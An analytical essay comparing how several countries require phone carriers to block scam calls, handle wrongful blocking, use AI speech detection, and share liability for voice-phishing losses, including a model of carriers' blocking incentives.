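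Since 15 December 2025, every American provider has also had to block calls from numbers on a "do-not-originate" list, which covers numbers that should never place a call, such as a bank's incoming-only line. The FCC order that created this duty, *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025), lets each carrier choose any reasonable list. Somos, a company that manages phone numbers, wanted a much stricter rule because about 70% of possible ten-digit numbers belong to no carrier. The FCC refused. Some older equipment cannot hold such a long list, and a trade association reported that carriers already had to fix blocking problems so that public-safety calls would connect.

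A carrier that tolerates illegal calls can lose its access to the network. Providers must register their anti-robocall plans in an FCC database, and other companies must refuse calls from any provider that the FCC removes from it. The FCC removed more than 1,300 providers in August 2025. On 2 September 2026 it removed another 14 and gave all other providers two days to start blocking their calls (FCC, 2026).

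The FCC can take months to order other companies to block a provider's traffic. It warned a provider named Belthrough about suspected illegal calls in September 2025 and issued a preliminary ruling in February 2026. It ordered the block in March, and the blocked traffic included calls impersonating banks and border officials, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). Cutting off a provider also disconnects any honest customers it has, but fines, the alternative, often achieve little. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine unpaid robocall penalties to the Justice Department, which actively pursued two of them.

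The FCC has since turned to calls from abroad. In October 2025 it proposed rules to make caller identity more accurate, especially on foreign calls, as Covington's *FCC Seeking Comment on Issues Related to Caller ID and TCPA Compliance* (2025) explains. Three consumer and privacy groups asked it to go further and prohibit foreign calls that use American numbers. They also wanted the FCC to wait before requiring phones to display callers' names, until there are better safeguards against fraud (EPIC, 2026). A false name on the screen would make a scam more convincing. On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

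Other countries concentrate on foreign calls that display a domestic number. India's telecom department switched on a central system in October 2024 and reported blocking 13.5 million such calls on the first day. Britain's Ofcom has required carriers since May 2023 to block calls with invalid numbers where this is technically feasible, and its 2024 guidance added calls from abroad that display a British landline number. That guidance left out mobile numbers because travellers use them to call home. In November 2025, the largest British networks signed a voluntary charter in which they promised the government to stop foreign call centres from spoofing British numbers within a year.

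EU law lets national authorities order carriers to block numbers in cases of fraud, and some member states have gone further. Since October 2024, France has required carriers to authenticate numbers and cut off calls that fail the check.

South Korean law prohibits falsifying a caller's number and requires carriers to help prevent it. The country's radio agency revoked the registration of an internet-telephone company, Onse Telink, for ignoring orders to stop spoofing. The agency had received reports of calls impersonating public institutions, including the postal service, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea revokes Onse Telink telecom licence over anti-voice phishing*. In July 2024 the science ministry announced that all phone lines and message accounts connected to a falsified number would be blocked, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Countered with AI Technology*.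 To limit the supply of SIM cards, it also planned to make people wait 180 days instead of 30 before taking out several more lines in the same name.

Gangs can avoid most of these checks by calling through a relay device full of genuine SIM cards, because the displayed number is then real.

### When a carrier blocks an honest caller

American rules on wrongful blocking are unusually detailed. A carrier that blocks calls based on analytics (software that looks for suspicious patterns) must notify the caller immediately, name a contact for disputes, and report on the progress of a dispute within 24 hours. The rules also protect emergency calls and let customers request a list of the calls their carrier has blocked.

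When a call fails, the network returns a numbered code. Carriers could once notify callers of a block with any of several codes, none of which showed who had blocked the call. TCN, a call-centre software company, told the FCC that it took 10 to 20 hours to trace a single wrongful block and open a dispute. The 2025 order therefore requires one code on internet-based networks, known as 603+, which carries the words "Network Blocked" and details of how to complain. Carriers had a year from the order's publication to introduce it.

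A bank's dialling system can read this code after an update, but someone calling from a mobile phone will probably notice only that the call failed. Carriers do not have to send the code when they block a number because it is on a do-not-originate list. A clinic whose call is labelled "spam likely" receives no code, because the call has not been blocked.

In South Korea, subscribers whose numbers the authorities have suspended for fraud can file an objection with the agency that requested the suspension. The radio agency and the police have agreed to make reporting and blocking faster and more accurate, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea steps up telecom coordination to combat voice phishing*.

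### Duties to look for scams

India gives its carriers the most specific instructions. Since the telecom regulator, TRAI, amended its spam rules in February 2025, operators have had to analyse calling patterns for signs such as very high call volumes, short calls and few incoming calls. Airtel was already using similar inputs. Operators must also act on an unregistered sender after five complaints in ten days, instead of the previous ten in seven days. An operator that misreports how much spam it carries pays 200,000 rupees the first time, 500,000 the second and 1 million each time after that.

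This is a duty to analyse metadata. TRAI's September 2026 amendments on AI-based detection and sharing suspicious numbers built on it. The lower threshold should stop spammers sooner, but it also makes it easier for five annoyed customers to get an honest business suspended.

GSMA, citing India's cybercrime agency, reports that the value of financial losses on Airtel's network has fallen by 68.7% and the number of cybercrimes by 14.3%. GSMA presents these declines as the combined effect of Airtel's measures but does not give the period or the figures for other networks. The gap between the two percentages suggests that a few very large losses may account for much of the drop in value.

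Australia imposes a broader duty. Since December 2020, an industry code has required carriers to identify, trace and block scam calls, and the regulator, ACMA, can enforce the code because it has registered it. The Scams Prevention Framework Act of February 2025 applies to whole sectors, starting with banks, carriers and some digital platforms. Once the minister designates a sector, its companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, report them and respond to victims. A separate code sets out the detailed requirements for each sector. The largest penalties exceed A$50 million.

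The act does not prescribe a technology. A regulator could one day argue that reasonable steps include offering customers an in-call detector, especially if every rival already does. A carrier would still have to obey interception law, so it could not simply start analysing every call on its network.

The United States requires much less detection. Carriers must check who their customers are and answer requests to trace illegal calls within 24 hours, but looking for suspicious calling patterns is voluntary. In its 2025 order, the FCC considered requiring analytics-based blocking but declined to do so for now.

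### Governments encourage speech analysis

The FCC came closest to addressing AI detection by carriers in August 2024, when it opened an inquiry into tools that analyse the content of calls in real time. The document (Federal Register, 2024) names Google's detector, which was then in testing, and Microsoft's Azure Operator Call Protection, which runs in the carrier's network. The FCC asked how it could encourage such tools, but did not propose requiring their use. It also asked whether they would work on landlines and in languages other than English, and whether they might block legitimate AI-generated calls, such as those from people with speech disabilities.

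The FCC thought the tools were promising but saw "significant" privacy risks. It also noted that if the caller has to consent to the analysis, a criminal can disable the detector by refusing. The document therefore raises the alternative of restricting what the software may do. It could be forbidden to record the call, keep a transcript, share the content or use the analysis for anything except a warning. Such limits would have ruled out the kind of audio collection that LG Uplus began two years later.

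In comments filed by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2024), twenty-six consumer, privacy and legal aid groups urged the FCC to prohibit any analysis of call content in the network. They argued that a system with access to everybody's conversations would attract hackers, and said that each of the three largest American carriers had recently had a data breach affecting at least a million customers. They also gave the example of the 988 suicide line, whose counsellors phone people back after a crisis. A detector would treat these calls like any others from a number the customer may not have saved.

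The groups accept detectors that run on the phone, but only if the customer installs them separately after a plain explanation. They want the FCC to forbid pre-installed ones. That ban would cover Samsung's detector, which is part of the phone app, and apparently Google's as well, even though Google's is off by default.

This position protects people who would never knowingly agree to such analysis. Its drawback is apparent in the KAIST interviews, where the people who felt sure they could not be fooled were the ones who would not install the app. A reasonable compromise would be to leave the detector off by default and clearly ask users during phone setup whether to turn it on, though the groups' wording would forbid this.

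The FCC's consumer advisory committee was more favourable. It recommended a workshop or similar initiative to encourage carriers to develop AI detection, while weighing the privacy risks, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Consumer Advisory Committee Adopts Final AI Robocall Recommendations* (2024).

The inquiry has not led to a requirement. In September 2026, the FCC listed its measures against robocalls in the *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard*. The list included customer checks, call authentication, blocking, labelling, enforcement and complaints, but not speech analysis.

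The South Korean government has done far more to promote speech analysis, though it also doesn't legally require carriers to use it. In August 2025, the science minister urged the three carriers to expand their use of AI and promised to help remove obstacles, according to MLex's *South Korea eyes more AI use in fight against voice-phishing crimes* (2025). Other agencies supplied recordings of criminals and granted exemptions from privacy rules. Money Today credits the ministry with the wider roll-out of detection in December 2025.

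The recordings are a subsidy in kind, because a company could not easily have bought them.

### Who repays the victim

Singapore is the most often cited example of a country that makes carriers pay for scam losses. Under its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, a bank that has failed in its duties repays the whole loss. If the bank has met its duties but the carrier has not, the carrier pays. If both have met their duties, the victim gets nothing under the framework.

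Under the framework, the carrier's duties concern only text messages, such as filtering out known malicious links. The framework covers victims who enter their details on a fake website after receiving a message that impersonates an institution. It does not cover voice phishing or transfers that victims make themselves (ZDNet Korea, *보이스피싱 돈은 은행서 빠졌는데, 배상은 통신사가?*, 2026), so the Jinju victim would have received nothing.

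Since October 2024, payment firms in Britain have had to repay scam victims who make the transfer themselves, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the repayment equally, and carriers do not have to contribute. The payments regulator reasons that fraud succeeds only through a payment, so financial firms have the central role.

The European Union is moving in a similar direction with new payment rules that negotiators agreed on in November 2025 but that do not apply yet. Payment firms would have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as the firm, and online platforms that leave reported fraud in place might have to reimburse the payment firms. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal required carriers to cooperate with payment firms and keep communications secure.

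In Australia, victims can claim compensation from any company covered by the framework whose failure to meet its duties contributed to the loss. A carrier could therefore have to compensate the victim of a scam that took place entirely by phone, but it owes nothing if it took reasonable steps.

South Korea is still deciding whether to make financial firms compensate voice phishing victims even when the firms have done nothing wrong. The government promised such a law in its August 2025 plan against the scams. In July 2026 the Financial Services Commission sent parliament a more detailed version, which Park (2026) describes in *Banks face full liability for voice phishing compensation*. The victim's bank and the institution that held the criminal's account would each pay half. A presidential decree would set the maximum payment between 10 million and 50 million won. Banks could avoid paying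 by proving that the customer was negligent, whereas under current rules victims must prove that the bank was at fault.

A victim who lost the 2025 average of about 54 million won would get back less than a fifth of that under the lowest limit and more than nine-tenths under the highest. The equal split is also hard to apply to a case like Jinju, where the gang wanted a cheque handed over in the street and there was no criminal's account.

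Banks object that the plan largely leaves out carriers, even though the fraud begins on phone networks. 이데일리 reported in June 2026 that banks were asking why they alone should pay, and that parliament might discuss making others liable too.

### The rules side by side

| Jurisdiction | Main duty of carriers | Legal force and start | Penalty | Protection for honest callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sign calls and block listed numbers | Binding; June 2021 and December 2025 | Fines, loss of network access | Notice and dispute contact after analytics-based blocking |
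| South Korea | Prevent caller ID spoofing | Binding; April 2015 | Can include loss of registration | Objection to the agency that requested a suspension |
| India | Analyse calling patterns for spam | Binding; amended February 2025 and September 2026 | Up to 1 million rupees per case of misreported spam | Five complaints needed before action on an unregistered sender |
| Australia | Trace and block scam calls; take reasonable steps against scams | Enforceable code, December 2020; act, February 2025, binding after designation | More than A$50 million under the act | Carrier must promptly reverse mistakes to keep its legal protection |
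| Singapore | Filter scam texts | Official guidelines; December 2024 | Repaying the victim | None for calls, which the framework does not cover |
| Britain | Block invalid numbers | Binding; May 2023 | Up to 10% of turnover | Mobile numbers left out of the 2024 guidance on calls from abroad |
| European Union | Cooperate with payment firms, as proposed in 2023 | Agreed November 2025, not yet applicable | Not yet in force | Left to national rules |

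South Korea's fines for providers that fail to take required measures against illegal spam range from 1% to 6% of related revenue, according to Telecompaper's *Korea to impose fines of up to 6% of revenue*.

### Would liability make carriers detect more, or block more?

Carriers that don't have to pay when customers lose money to scams have little financial reason to prevent those losses, apart from protecting their reputation. Making them pay should lead them to invest in better detection, but better detectors are expensive. The cheapest way to miss fewer scams is to lower the existing detector's threshold for flagging a call, which also blocks more legitimate calls.

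Which effect is stronger depends on who bears the cost of mistakes. Let *L* be the victim's loss from a scam that gets through and *c* the cost to honest people of a wrong block. If the carrier bears a share *m* of the loss and a share *k* of the cost of a wrong block, it saves money by blocking a call when the probability of a scam is above

*kc* / (*kc* + *mL*)

If the two shares are equal, they cancel out and leave *c* / (*c* + *L*), the threshold that is best for everyone. Take the earlier invented figures of $500 for the loss and $100 for a wrong block:

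| Carrier's share of the loss | Carrier's share of the cost of a wrong block | Carrier blocks above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 100% | 5% | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |

In the first row, a call with a 40% chance of being a scam still connects, although blocking it would be better overall. In the second row, the carrier blocks calls that have only a 2% chance of being scams. Liability therefore works well only if wrongly blocked callers can also make the carrier pay, or if a regulator makes it pay on their behalf.

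Existing law tends to protect carriers that block calls by mistake. The FCC knew of no provider that had faced liability for blocking do-not-originate numbers since the agency first allowed the practice in 2017. Australia's act protects companies from lawsuits for up to 28 days while they disrupt and investigate a suspected scam, but only if the action is proportionate and the company promptly reverses any mistake. Without those conditions, carriers would be liable for missed scams but not for wrong blocks, which would push them to block more legitimate calls.

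Liability can also lead to too many warnings. The South Korean draft would let banks reduce or refuse compensation to customers who went ahead with a transfer despite repeated warnings. That would give banks a reason to warn almost everybody, because each warning is a possible defence. If alerts from a carrier's app also counted, customers who had learned to ignore a detector that was usually wrong could lose their compensation.

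The Korean carriers' association, KTOA, rejects no-fault liability. It argues that carriers cannot see bank accounts or transactions and may not listen to calls, so such liability would amount to forcing them to wiretap. It compares a carrier to a car rental firm whose car a criminal has used, according to iNews24's *통신업계 "보이스피싱 배상책임?⋯통신사가 불법 감청하란 얘기"* (2026). At a KTOA seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Noh Jin-hong said that the law normally imposes no-fault liability on whoever controls the danger, such as a driver or a manufacturer.

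The argument is strong against making carriers liable for everything said on a call. It is weaker when it presents paying and wiretapping as the only options, because carriers have other tools. KTOA lists blocking spoofed foreign calls, AI detection, suspending criminals' lines and facial checks on people who open a phone account. Carriers also control who gets the SIM cards that relay operators need. A carrier that claims to have prevented 290 billion won in losses in a month will also have trouble convincing parliament that it can do little about fraud.

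Fault-based liability would answer much of the objection. A carrier could owe compensation if it ignored a report about a number or sold dozens of SIMs to one person without checks, but not merely because a scammer had used its network. But once a carrier had met the listed duties, it would have no further financial reason to improve.

There is little evidence on whether liability reduces fraud. Noh pointed out that British fraud cases rose by 7% to 248,070 in 2025, and losses by 19% to £576 million, after repayment became compulsory, while Korean losses more than halved in 2026 without such a rule. The British rise does not show that liability fails, because banks pay there, not carriers, and fraud might have risen more without the rule. Victims also have more reason to report a fraud when they can get their money back. The 19% rise implies losses of about £484 million in 2024, more than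 the £450.7 million in an earlier count, so the coverage of the figures may have changed too. The Korean fall began from a record year and coincided with many other measures.

Korean banks provide a little evidence for the other side. Park reports that they have been investing in AI fraud detection ahead of the proposed law, and selling insurance that typically repays up to 70% of a loss, with a maximum of 10 million won. The prospect of liability may be one reason, and record losses in 2025 another. An industry official also told Park that banks would have to tighten controls on remote transfers to qualify for exemptions, which would make banking less convenient. That would be the over-blocking effect, but so far it is a prediction from an industry that opposes the law.

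Australia could supply better evidence, because its act covers carriers and phone scams. Researchers would need to track how much carriers' customers lose to scams and how many legitimate calls carriers block, before and after the act's duties begin. ACMA's existing count of blocked calls would not be enough.
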